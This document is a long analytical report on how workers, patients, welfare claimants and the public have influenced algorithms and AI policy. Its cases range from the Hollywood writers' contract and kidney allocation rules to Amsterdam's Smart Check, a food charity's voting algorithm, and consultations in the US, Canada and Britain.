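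Under the new contract, AI cannot count as a writer, and text it generates cannot count as source material. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so without this rule, a studio could have used AI to generate a poor first draft and hired a writer to "rewrite" it at the lower rate. Studios also have to tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and cannot make them use AI. Writers can choose to use it if the studio agrees.

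The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild only reserved the right to argue that such training was unlawful. Studios also remained free to use AI in work the contract didn't cover.

The difference between the annual meetings the studios offered and the terms they signed is about as clear a case of influence as one can find. The studios had stated their position in advance, so we don't have to guess what they would have done without the strike. The writers had influence because they could stop work, which makes this case poor evidence for consultation. If anything, it suggests that the consultation the studios offered was a substitute for giving the writers what they wanted.

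It is much harder to say whether the terms improved writers' lives. By the guild's count, television writing jobs fell 42% in the 2023–24 season. That season included the strike, and the studios were also cutting back after years of heavy spending on streaming, so the fall cannot be attributed to AI or the contract. The terms might have prevented a larger fall, but checking that would require knowing how many scripts the studios would have started with AI without them, and the studios have no reason to publish that.

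Unions at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital group, bargained over new technology without a strike. In the 2000s the company introduced an electronic health record system called HealthConnect, which threatened the jobs of people who filed and fetched paper records. Kaiser agreed with a coalition of its unions to retrain and redeploy employees whose work the system replaced, and to involve union representatives in introducing it. The system wasn't AI, but a hospital that automates its paperwork with AI today would face much the same problem.

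Unlike the Hollywood case, the Kaiser case has a study of its results. Adam Seth Litwin, who studies technology and labour relations, found in 2011 that the new system improved clinics' performance more where employees were more involved. But the clinics were not chosen at random, and a clinic with a good manager might both involve its staff and handle new software well.

The promise of retraining probably mattered as much as the involvement. A records clerk who expects to lose her job has no reason to explain how the filing really works, since that would only speed up her departure. If she knows she will have another job, she can help without putting herself out of work. An employer that wants to learn from its staff may therefore have to settle what happens to them before asking for their advice.

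Agreements like this protect only the people they cover. In April 2024, hundreds of nurses demonstrated in San Francisco against Kaiser's use of AI, which they said threatened patient care. Their union, the California Nurses Association, had stayed out of the partnership between Kaiser and the other unions.

### French courts and the pilot project

French law requires companies with at least 50 employees to consult an elected staff committee before they introduce new technology. The committee usually has one month to give its opinion, or two if it brings in an expert. The employer must wait for the opinion but does not have to follow it. This gives the committee less power than a German works council has over monitoring software.

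In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled against a company that had begun piloting several AI tools before its committee had finished the consultation. The company argued that it was only experimenting, but the court decided that the pilot already amounted to putting the tools into use and ordered the company to suspend them until the consultation was over. Courts in Créteil and Paris made similar orders later that year.

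The reasoning about pilots could affect many companies. In the 2025 Weizenbaum survey, 62% of German companies used AI regularly and another 12% had it only in pilot projects, and the length of pilots was a common source of conflict. A pilot can be a sensible way to find out what staff think, because people give better advice about a tool after using it. But it can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because after six months employees have reorganised their work around the tool, the company has paid for the licences, and going back would be expensive.

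The orders suspended the tools only until the committee had given its opinion, after which the employer could restart them unchanged. The rulings are therefore evidence that courts will enforce the right to be consulted, but they do not show that consultation improved the tools or working conditions.

Even so, the threat of suspension gives a committee some bargaining power. Suppose a company pays €20,000 a month for a tool it cannot use during a three-month court case. It loses €60,000, and starting the consultation earlier and accepting a request or two might have cost less. That gives employers a reason to consult on time, though they could also hold a quick, empty consultation that satisfies the court.

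### What the European Union may require

European Union law gives workers several protections against software that manages them. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires human oversight of automated decisions and consultation of workers, but only on digital platforms such as delivery apps. The AI Act covers certain uses of AI in employment, and employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system, but not consult them. According to Pannini and Benassi, the Act's requirements for human oversight of algorithmic management will apply only from December 2027.

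Aloisi and De Stefano point to several gaps in these rules. Some management software falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI. A system can also comply with data protection law, which limits what an employer may do with personal data, and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts, much as in the warehouse example. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies already used AI or algorithmic management. They also cite research by Eurofound, an EU agency, in which algorithmic monitoring of performance was associated with exhaustion and work-family conflict.

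Aloisi and De Stefano propose a set of rights for all workplaces, whatever the technology. Employers would have to assess a system's risks before introducing it and throughout its use, offer independent human review of decisions, and suspend systems that cause harm. Employers would also remain responsible for software bought from a supplier. Aloisi and De Stefano also want collective bargaining to cover how these systems are designed and introduced, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it.

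An employer could fairly object that bargaining over every update would be slow, particularly when a supplier changes its model every few months. Employers and workers could instead bargain once over limits, such as no automatic dismissals or no pay cuts based on a sentiment score, and negotiate again only when an update would cross them. The German companies that signed AI agreements in 2025 may be trying something like this, since a general agreement saves them from starting again with each new tool.

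The European Commission plans to address some of these gaps with a new law, the Quality Jobs Act. It asked unions and employers' organisations for their views on five areas by 28 September (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). One was algorithmic management and AI at work, where the aims were to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. In a briefing for the European Parliament, *Towards a quality jobs act*, Pape (2026) warned that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas.

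The Commission had still not published its proposal by early December 2026. The construction unions' federation EFBWW reported that 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters on 1 December to press for a strong law, although their demands were about subcontracting and labour agencies, not algorithms. On 3 December, *Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun* (2026), a news item from the Finnish unions' EU office, Finunions, gave 15 December as the expected date for the proposal.

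After the Commission publishes its proposal for the Quality Jobs Act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on the text. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for putting it into national law came five years later. On the same timetable, a right to consultation or bargaining in the Quality Jobs Act would reach most workplaces around the end of 2031. By then, many employers will have replaced their current AI systems several times.

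## How often have affected people altered an algorithm that decides about them?

Employees can sometimes strike or ask a court to suspend a tool, but benefit claimants and patients waiting for an organ usually can't, and may not know that an algorithm is involved. The best evidence on how often such people change an algorithm comes from reviews of projects that tried to involve them, and it suggests that they rarely get the chance.

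### Eighty projects that called themselves participatory

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers about AI systems designed with participatory methods, in fields such as education, healthcare and public services. It recorded what participants could affect, who chose them and how often they took part.

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
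|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model itself, such as the data it uses or the score at which it flags someone | 8 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

Between 8 and 16 of the 80 projects (10% to 20%) went beyond the interface and let participants discuss the system's purpose, its model or both. The exact number depends on how many projects did both, which is unknown. Fewer may have given participants influence over either, because the designers could still have ignored what they heard.

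The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because this kind of review will miss most successful vetoes. A team that participants had persuaded not to use AI would probably never have published a paper about designing an AI system. In other respects, the sample probably overstates how much influence affected people have, because these teams had chosen to involve them, which most developers of algorithms don't claim to do.

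Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects, and several blamed a lack of time and money. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time. Another admitted that their team had started with people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit.

### What companies do

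Guidance on responsible AI recommends much more than this. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving people partly to give them more power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI and interviewed ten of them.

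Only 11% of those surveyed said their company involved people to give agency to those the system affected. The most common reason, given by 58%, was to understand what stakeholders needed. Stakeholders can include affected people, but companies mostly asked their users. Typical users had been involved by 58%, people affected by the system without using it by 11%, and the general public by 4%.

About 28% of respondents (36 people) said their system affected the general public, but only about five respondents had involved the public at all, which is at most one in seven of those 36. Kallina and colleagues also found that developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a difference, though the results show no sign of a strong one.

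Companies also tended to consult stakeholders late. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, which take place after somebody has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had seen a company set a system's objective with its users or the people it would affect. Eight said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had found a serious risk to a vulnerable group and said management cared only about the bad press.

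Most of the survey's respondents came from a paid online panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry. But they fit what Delgado and colleagues found in research projects, which face less commercial pressure.

The following three cases are therefore exceptions. Each left a detailed record because the organisers were unusually open or the stakes were unusually high. They show how affected people can change an algorithm, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

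### Who gets the next kidney

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules that computers use to rank patients for each donated kidney. In the early 2000s, the ranking depended mainly on waiting time. A kidney that might last for decades could therefore go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient could get one that soon failed, and then have to rejoin the list. *Voices in the Code* (2022), a book by David Robinson, follows the ten-year effort, begun in 2004, to replace these rules.

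The network's experts first proposed a measure called life years from transplant, or LYFT. It was the estimated time a patient would live with a transplant minus the estimated time they would live without one, with each year on dialysis counted as 0.8 of a year. Suppose a young patient would live 30 years with a working transplant or 15 years on dialysis. The gain is 30 − (0.8 × 15), or 18 years. For an older patient who would live 12 years with a working transplant or 6 years on dialysis, the gain is 12 − (0.8 × 6), or 7.2 years. The proposed score combined this gain with credit for time already spent on dialysis, and gave the gain more weight when the donated kidney was better.

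At a public forum in Dallas in 2007 and in the years of comment that followed, patients and doctors objected that LYFT would push older people down the list for almost every good kidney. Some doctors also doubted that anyone could predict each patient's survival well enough to rank people by it. The network gave up LYFT. In 2011 it suggested giving most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped that too after federal civil rights officials warned that it would be unlawful age discrimination.

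The rules that took effect in December 2014 use a simpler measure, estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS), which depends on only four facts about the patient: age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. For an adult over 25 who is on dialysis and doesn't have diabetes, the score is

0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if they have had a transplant before.

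A lower score means longer expected survival. A 30-year-old who has spent one year on dialysis and never had a transplant scores about 0.45. The full formula also includes terms for diabetes. If this patient had diabetes, the score would rise to about 1.57, roughly that of a 54-year-old without diabetes.

The main difference from LYFT is that the score has less influence. A presentation from Optum Health Education shows that the rules sort kidneys into four quality bands, and patients with the best 20% of EPTS scores get priority only for the best 20% of kidneys. Even for those kidneys, patients whose immune systems would reject almost any donor come first. Outside the top 20% of patients, the score doesn't affect priority. For most kidneys, waiting time is again the largest factor, and the National Academies also list distance from the donor's hospital and whether the patient is a child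 or has donated an organ.

This is strong evidence of influence because the network had published its original plan. It is less clear who had that influence. Transplant doctors and other professionals did much of the talking, and patients were a minority. Legal pressure best explains why the network dropped age matching. Simulations also mattered, because the network used them to forecast who would gain and lose under each proposal and published the results, which gave people specific effects to object to. Without those forecasts, a 60-year-old could hardly have known how a formula about life years would affect people that age.

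Whether the outcome was better depends on the goal. The objectors won a fairer chance for older patients, but a rule built around LYFT should have produced more years of life in total. After the 2014 change, older patients still received a smaller share of transplants than before. Black patients received a larger share, largely because the new rules counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor had listed the patient much later. That change was separate from the replacement of LYFT.

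The reform also took ten years of debate, according to the Optum presentation, even though the network had decided not to tackle differences between regions. Patients spent that decade under rules that almost everybody wanted to change. The network has since continued to ask for views. In early 2022, it had 431 participants compare pairs of patient profiles to show which characteristics should count most (OPTN, 2022). This was a consultation, because a committee would then decide which options to simulate.

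### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began to develop Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city took unusual care, partly because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

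The Participation Council, an official body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, spoke for welfare recipients. It could advise the city but not block anything. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years into the project. The council was still unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it told the city to stop the project.

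The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing every applicant's personal data in this way. It also objected to using year of birth to predict fraud and to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site. The developers then removed age and other variables that might discriminate, but the city went ahead with the project.

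The council changed what data the model used but not whether the city would try it on real applicants. Its influence on the data was real, since year of birth was in the model the council saw and not in the final version, though the city's own checks might have removed it later anyway. The council still did not accept the model, and it stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea.

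Removing suspect variables did not make the model fair. The model used no information on nationality, but other characteristics can stand in for it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, checked against investigators' judgments.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
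| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against foreigners by the first two measures and against Dutch citizens by the third. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, no adjustment can equalise all of these measures at once. City officials chose the first measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice affected the final model more than deleting a variable did. It was a value judgment, on which welfare recipients' opinions are worth as much as a data scientist's.

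The developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, until Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The adjustment made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Still, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

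In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. openresearch.amsterdam reports instead that the model seemed to beat the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' less favorable findings are more convincing because they are based on detailed counts that the city supplied.

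The extra investigations happened because the city had set the score for flagging someone too low. The reversed bias is harder to interpret, and some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 75 people, for instance, a gap of about this size would mean 41 women and 34 men, a difference that could easily arise by luck. De Koning thought the city could not definitely say that the model did not discriminate, which is a weaker claim than saying that it did.

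Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights expert advising the city, had recommended ending it earlier that month. Groot Wassink later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised it.

The city stopped the project mainly because of technical testing. The team had known since the first tests that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, and officials had continued for 20 months after the Participation Council told them to stop. De Koning and others wanted another year to improve the model, but political pressure made the test results decisive. The Participation Council's objections may have made politicians more alert to discrimination, but elected councillors learned of the project only in the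 month the pilot was due to start. openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation crucial to the model's development, which is fair for the choice of variables but overstates participation's role in the decision to stop.

Cancelling the model protected future applicants from its mistakes, but caseworkers still assessed them, and the city's own tests found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said its members had always considered the old system discriminatory too. They and other advocates would have preferred the city to address the cost of living and the paperwork that claimants face. The city estimated that Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Participation Council closed in 2024, after the city's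 executive proposed in December 2023 to repeal the ordinance that established it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

### A food charity whose stakeholders' models voted

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers each had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe spending a year helping the people involved design an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go.

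The participants were 3 members of staff and 20 donors, volunteers and representatives of recipient organisations. All but one were white. Only the staff of recipient organisations represented the people who ate the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them.

Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, how long they had gone without a donation, and several other factors. A program used these choices to build a model of how much weight the participant gave each factor. If someone kept choosing a distant shelter in a poor area over a nearby one in a rich area, their model would give poverty a lot of weight. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten thought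 the learned model represented them better and five preferred the rules they had written.

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings with a method called the Borda count. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one point and a third place none. Participants agreed that some groups should have more say than others, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

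In a made-up example, a nearby pantry, a shelter in a poor area and a school club could all use a delivery of bread. For simplicity, everyone within a group ranks the three in the same order.

| Group and its votes | Nearby pantry | Shelter in a poor area | School club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | 1st, 92 points | 3rd, 0 points | 2nd, 46 points |
| Recipient organisations (24) | 3rd, 0 points | 1st, 48 points | 2nd, 24 points |
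| Volunteers (19) | 2nd, 19 points | 1st, 38 points | 3rd, 0 points |
| Donors (11) | 3rd, 0 points | 1st, 22 points | 2nd, 11 points |
| Total | 111 points | 108 points | 81 points |

The pantry narrowly wins, although three of the four groups put the shelter first. If each group had 25 votes, the shelter would win with 150 points against 75 for each of the others. The weights can therefore matter as much as people's preferences, and here they favour the charity's staff. But the participants chose those weights themselves, mostly because they thought the staff understood the whole operation best. A dispatcher makes the final choice from the twelve recipients with the most points.

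This gave participants far more influence than almost any project in Delgado and colleagues' review, because their preferences went directly into the calculation without a designer interpreting them. To see what difference this made, the researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated in 2018.

| | Dispatchers' choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, where 0 is perfectly equal and 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
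| Share of donations going to the half of recipients who got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Typical (median) poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Typical (median) distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are impressive results, since the food went to poorer areas and was shared more evenly without longer drives. But participation doesn't explain all of them. Choosing recipients at random would have shared the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so improving on the dispatchers' evenness didn't require anyone's preferences. Random choice would not have favoured poorer areas, though, so that gain came from the weights in the participants' models.

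The charity's staff might have achieved the same result alone. They already wanted a fairer distribution, and an algorithm that used only their three models would probably also have improved on rushed phone calls. *WeBuildAI* doesn't report that comparison, so it can't separate the effect of involving everyone from the effect of using an algorithm. The simulation also checked whether recipients were open and took that kind of food, but not whether they would have accepted the delivery on the day. Dispatchers may have favoured certain organisations because they were the ones that accepted deliveries.

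All the participants also said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Eight felt more sympathy for the charity, in some cases because they had seen how hard the choices were. This wasn't manufactured consent, because the participants' models did vote. However, one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

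The charity later got a different tool. *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, by Food Rescue Hero, the organisation behind the charity's software, traces its Suggested Nonprofits feature to the research with Lee. The feature removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest. Recipients rank higher if they are close to the donor or haven't had a recent donation. As Food Rescue Hero describes it, the ranking uses set factors, with no vote among stakeholders' models.

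The charity's staff had given the most weight to travel time and the date of the last donation. Donors, volunteers and recipients had spread their weight more evenly across factors that included poverty and access to food. The tool does not yet use outside data on food insecurity. Food Rescue Hero wants to add this data later but says it is missing for some of the areas where its partners work. The omission may therefore have nothing to do with whose views prevailed, but for now the tool is closer to what the staff wanted than to what the other groups wanted.

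A dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue says the feature has helped spread donations to newer and underserved organisations. Food Rescue Hero gives no figures for donations before and after the feature was introduced. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the researchers behind the voting system, still relies on the simulation with donations from 2018.

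## When does public consultation on technology move the decision?

The kidney rules, Smart Check and the food charity's algorithm were exceptions. Researchers can better estimate how often ordinary consultations change decisions by tracking what happened to proposals from many of them. Most of these studies cover local government, the environment and American regulation, but governments consult on technology in much the same way.

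### What became of 555 proposals in Spain

Font et al. (2018) tracked what happened to proposals from 39 participation processes that Spanish local authorities ran. Some processes were participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of the town's money, while others drew up long-term plans. The proposals ranged from a walking trail near a castle to new local rules on noise. The researchers got reliable information on 555 proposals. Of these, authorities carried out 36% in full and about 32% partly or in altered form, and dropped about 32%.

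The authorities acted at least partly on two-thirds of the proposals, far more than we would expect if consultation were only for show. But in 32 of the 39 processes, the authority carried out only some proposals in full, so it could easily have picked the convenient ones. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each feature changed a proposal's chances with the others held constant.

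| Feature of the proposal | Chance that the authority dropped it | Chance that it carried it out in full |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both supported it | 20% | 46% |
| At least one of the two groups did not | 50% | 17% |
| Low cost | 21% | 49% |
| High cost | 44% | 24% |
| Fitted the authority's existing practice | 24% | 42% |
| Broke with existing practice | 40% | 26% |
| Came from a participatory budget | 19% | 51% |
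| Came from another kind of process | 36% | 30% |

Because support inside the authority matters, the 36% is weaker evidence that residents influenced decisions. If politicians and civil servants already wanted the walking trail, they might have built it anyway, and Font et al. think this is true of many successful proposals. Proposals that the two groups did not both support provide better evidence, and authorities still carried out 17% of these in full. Some of these proposals had the support of one group, so the rate for those that neither group supported was probably lower.

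The overall figures may also be too favourable. Badly run processes often leave no documents, so the researchers could not include them. Much of their information came from municipal staff. Interviewees usually judged which proposals broke with existing practice, and an official who knows the town dropped an idea may remember it as more radical than it seemed at the time.

Participatory budgets did best, probably because the authority had committed the money before anyone made a proposal, and residents often checked afterwards whether it kept its word. Proposals also did better when the authority had paid for facilitators, consultants and information for the participants. That could be because discussion improved the proposals, or because an authority that spends money on a consultation already intends to listen. A town's size and wealth made no detectable difference.

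If the same pattern holds for AI, people who ask for a clearer letter explaining an automated decision have a good chance of getting one. People who ask the government to retrain or abandon the model would be less likely to succeed, because those changes are expensive and conflict with its plans.

### When participants can shape the decision

Environmental research covers more countries and compares processes that gave people different amounts of power. In *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) used published case studies of public decisions, such as management plans and permits, in 22 Western democracies. They found more than 2,000 cases, judged that 639 had enough detail, and randomly selected 307 of these.

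Three trained readers separately scored each case on 259 variables, mostly on a scale from 0 to 4. They discussed mistakes and differing interpretations but did not have to agree, and the researchers averaged their scores, giving more weight to those the readers felt sure of. The readers scored the final decision from −4 to 4, where 0 meant that the environment would fare as it would under business as usual and 4 meant close to the best result possible. Each of these scores is therefore a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which the readers had to estimate from someone else's account.

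The table gives the main results for four features of participation. Each figure is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely cases differ), when that feature rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

| Feature of the process | New knowledge or ideas in the decision | Environmental strength of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Structured methods, such as professional facilitation | 0.46 | 0.10 |
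| Participants' power to shape the decision | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Amount of communication | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| How well participants represented the public's interests | 0.06 | −0.10 |

The top three figures in the first column are clearly different from zero, but in the second column only the figure for power is. More communication by itself was associated with slightly less use of what participants knew, perhaps because people can state opinions through a long series of meetings without anyone working through them. Facilitation seems to have helped get participants' knowledge used in the decision, but it didn't reliably make the decision greener.

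These correlations have the same weakness as the Spanish ones, because an agency that wants strong protection may also be willing to share power with environmentalists. But across 305 cases from this research, participants' power to shape the decision predicted stronger environmental provisions even after accounting for the agency's own goals, and did so more consistently than any other feature of the process. Communication and broad representation also predicted stronger provisions, though communication was linked only to better conservation, not to better protection of people's health.

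Decisions were also more pro-environmental when the participants held greener views. This means that sharing power produces what the participants want, which other affected people may not want. The evidence comes only from cases that someone found interesting enough to write up, and a reader scoring those cases may rate a process as more open than it was if they know it ended well.

### Do comments change American regulations?

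Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US federal agencies must publish a proposal for most binding rules, accept written comments from anyone, and consider those comments before issuing the final rule. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency arbitrarily ignored the comments. The proposal also gives researchers a dated record of what the agency planned to do, which most consultations lack.

Estimates of how often comments matter differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with a large economic impact, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change policy significantly less often. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) summarises a study by Love that counted the comments agencies cited in 854 rules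 from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of those citations, the agency did not change the binding text in response to the comment.

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people respond to proposed rules, used a language model to compare 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a comment and a provision on the same subject. In 14% of the pairs, the final rule used phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 16%, the agency addressed the concern in its own words. The sample included only provisions that the agency had changed or added, so the rate for all comments must be lower. The final rule used the comment's wording in 26% of pairs with an entirely new provision, compared with 11% of pairs with a modified one.

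None of these figures establishes that the comments caused the changes. Fan and Yao came closer to testing that by examining single obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, in 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 52% of the rest. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

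The remaining gap of 17 percentage points could be due to differences between rules, since a controversial rule may attract more comments and also need more rewriting. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, those with many comments had about 1.5 times the odds of revision. The margin of error ran from 0.8 to 2.9, so comments may have had no effect or quite a large one. The agency also revised obligations about equally often whether they had attracted opponents or supporters, which suggests it was not deciding by how many commenters were on each side.

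### Whose comments count

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence on rules, but later research with more data found that it did. One later study, by Yackee and Yackee, found that business commenters influenced final rules and others did not. Businesses may succeed because they can pay lawyers and engineers to write comments that an agency can use. They can also threaten to sue, or talk to officials before the agency proposes a rule.

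The stage before the formal comment period matters because an agency has fewer commitments then. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research that found organised interests had extensive influence both before and during that period. Individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organised groups sent enormous comments, apparently to fill the official record with material for a later lawsuit.

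Sending the same letter thousands of times does not seem to help much. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the EPA and found that they got a limited procedural response but not a substantive one. Campaigns may still help indirectly, because larger ones tend to involve members of Congress, and coalitions with more members on their side are more likely to win.

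Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI policy. They excluded 10,452, mainly because comments that short were unlikely to contain much substance. Individuals had written about four fifths of the excluded comments. Among the 2,664 comments in the final sample, businesses supplied less evidence than others in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

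This finding offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. It doesn't show that the better-sourced comments had more effect, because the researchers measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. If officials sort comments as the researchers did, a one-paragraph account of how an algorithm stopped someone's benefits will be among the first they set aside.

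### Toronto: consulted after the main choice

In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency that redevelops the city's lakeshore, held a competition among companies to plan a 12-acre site called Quayside. It chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, which wanted to build a neighbourhood full of sensors and collect data on how people used it. The public meetings came afterwards, and the two partners did not publish their first agreement until the following summer. Residents could discuss how the district should handle their data, but they could not use the meetings to choose another partner or an ordinary neighbourhood.

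Sidewalk Labs published a plan of about 1,500 pages in June 2019 and said more than 21,000 people had contributed to it. The plan covered 190 acres, extending far beyond Quayside. By then opponents had formed a campaign called #BlockSidewalk, and a civil liberties group had gone to court. In October the company agreed to go back to 12 acres and dropped its proposed trust to oversee data collected in the district.

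These were large concessions from the plan the company had published and preferred. But the company made them in negotiations with Waterfront Toronto, which could still refuse to go ahead and was itself under pressure from the campaign. The company's own consultation had ended with a plan covering nearly sixteen times the area of the original site.

Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020. Its chief executive, Daniel Doctoroff, blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, while many opponents credited their campaign. Both explanations could be partly right, because the concessions left the company less land on which to earn back its costs and so may have made the project less able to survive a downturn. Because nobody can tell whether a 190-acre project would have survived the pandemic, the cancellation is weaker evidence of public influence than the concessions are.

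### Canada: a month to answer, and a machine to read the answers

Canada's government consulted much earlier, before it had published a draft of its new AI strategy. The public consultation ran from 1 to 31 October 2025, while a task force of experts, many of them from industry, prepared advice. The themes included safety and public trust, but also faster adoption, commercialisation and the growth of Canadian AI companies. People could therefore say more about how the country should expand its use of AI than about whether it should.

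Critics in Canadian civil society objected to the one-month deadline. A short deadline changes who responds as well as how many do. A month is long enough for a company with a policy department, which may already have most of its answer written. A union that has to ask its branches, or a disability charity with two staff, may need that long to find out what its members think. In Philadelphia, residents had to threaten a protest to get a couple of weeks to review a 400-page application.

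The government still received more than 11,000 responses and used language models from several companies to help sort and summarise them. One of these companies, Cohere, is a Canadian AI developer with an obvious interest in the strategy, and its chief AI officer sat on the task force. These ties are a good reason to have people check the summary, though they don't show that the model slanted it.

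A summary of consultation responses is hard to check because it can be accurate and still leave out the most useful comments. Summarizing by theme is a good way to find out what most people think, but it tends to miss the few who know something the government doesn't. Suppose 11 of 11,000 responses come from people who handle asylum claims, and all of them warn about the same flaw in translation software. A list of the 20 most common themes will not include their warning, because only one respondent in 1,000 raised it. If officials read 500 responses picked at random, they have only about a 40% chance of seeing even one of the 11.

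Human readers miss things too, especially when they have 11,000 responses and a deadline. The government could partly address this by publishing the responses, as American agencies do, so that the asylum workers could check whether their point had been noticed. It is harder to establish what the Canadian consultation changed. There is no earlier draft of the strategy to compare, so a recommendation that appears in both the responses and the strategy might have been planned before the consultation.

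### Britain: a preferred option that lost

The British government did say in advance what it wanted. In December 2024 it opened a ten-week consultation on whether AI companies could train their models on copyrighted work. It set out four options:

- leave the law as it was;
- require a licence in all cases;
- allow training with few restrictions;
- allow training unless the owner of the work had opted out, with more openness about what companies used.

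It named the last as its preference. Anyone looking for consultation theatre would have been suspicious at once.

Musicians, authors and newspapers organised against it. More than 1,000 musicians released an album of near-silence recorded in empty studios, and newspapers ran the same protest on their front pages. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to add transparency rules to the government's data bill. The Lords eventually gave way, but the Act, passed in June 2025, required the government to report on copyright and AI within nine months.

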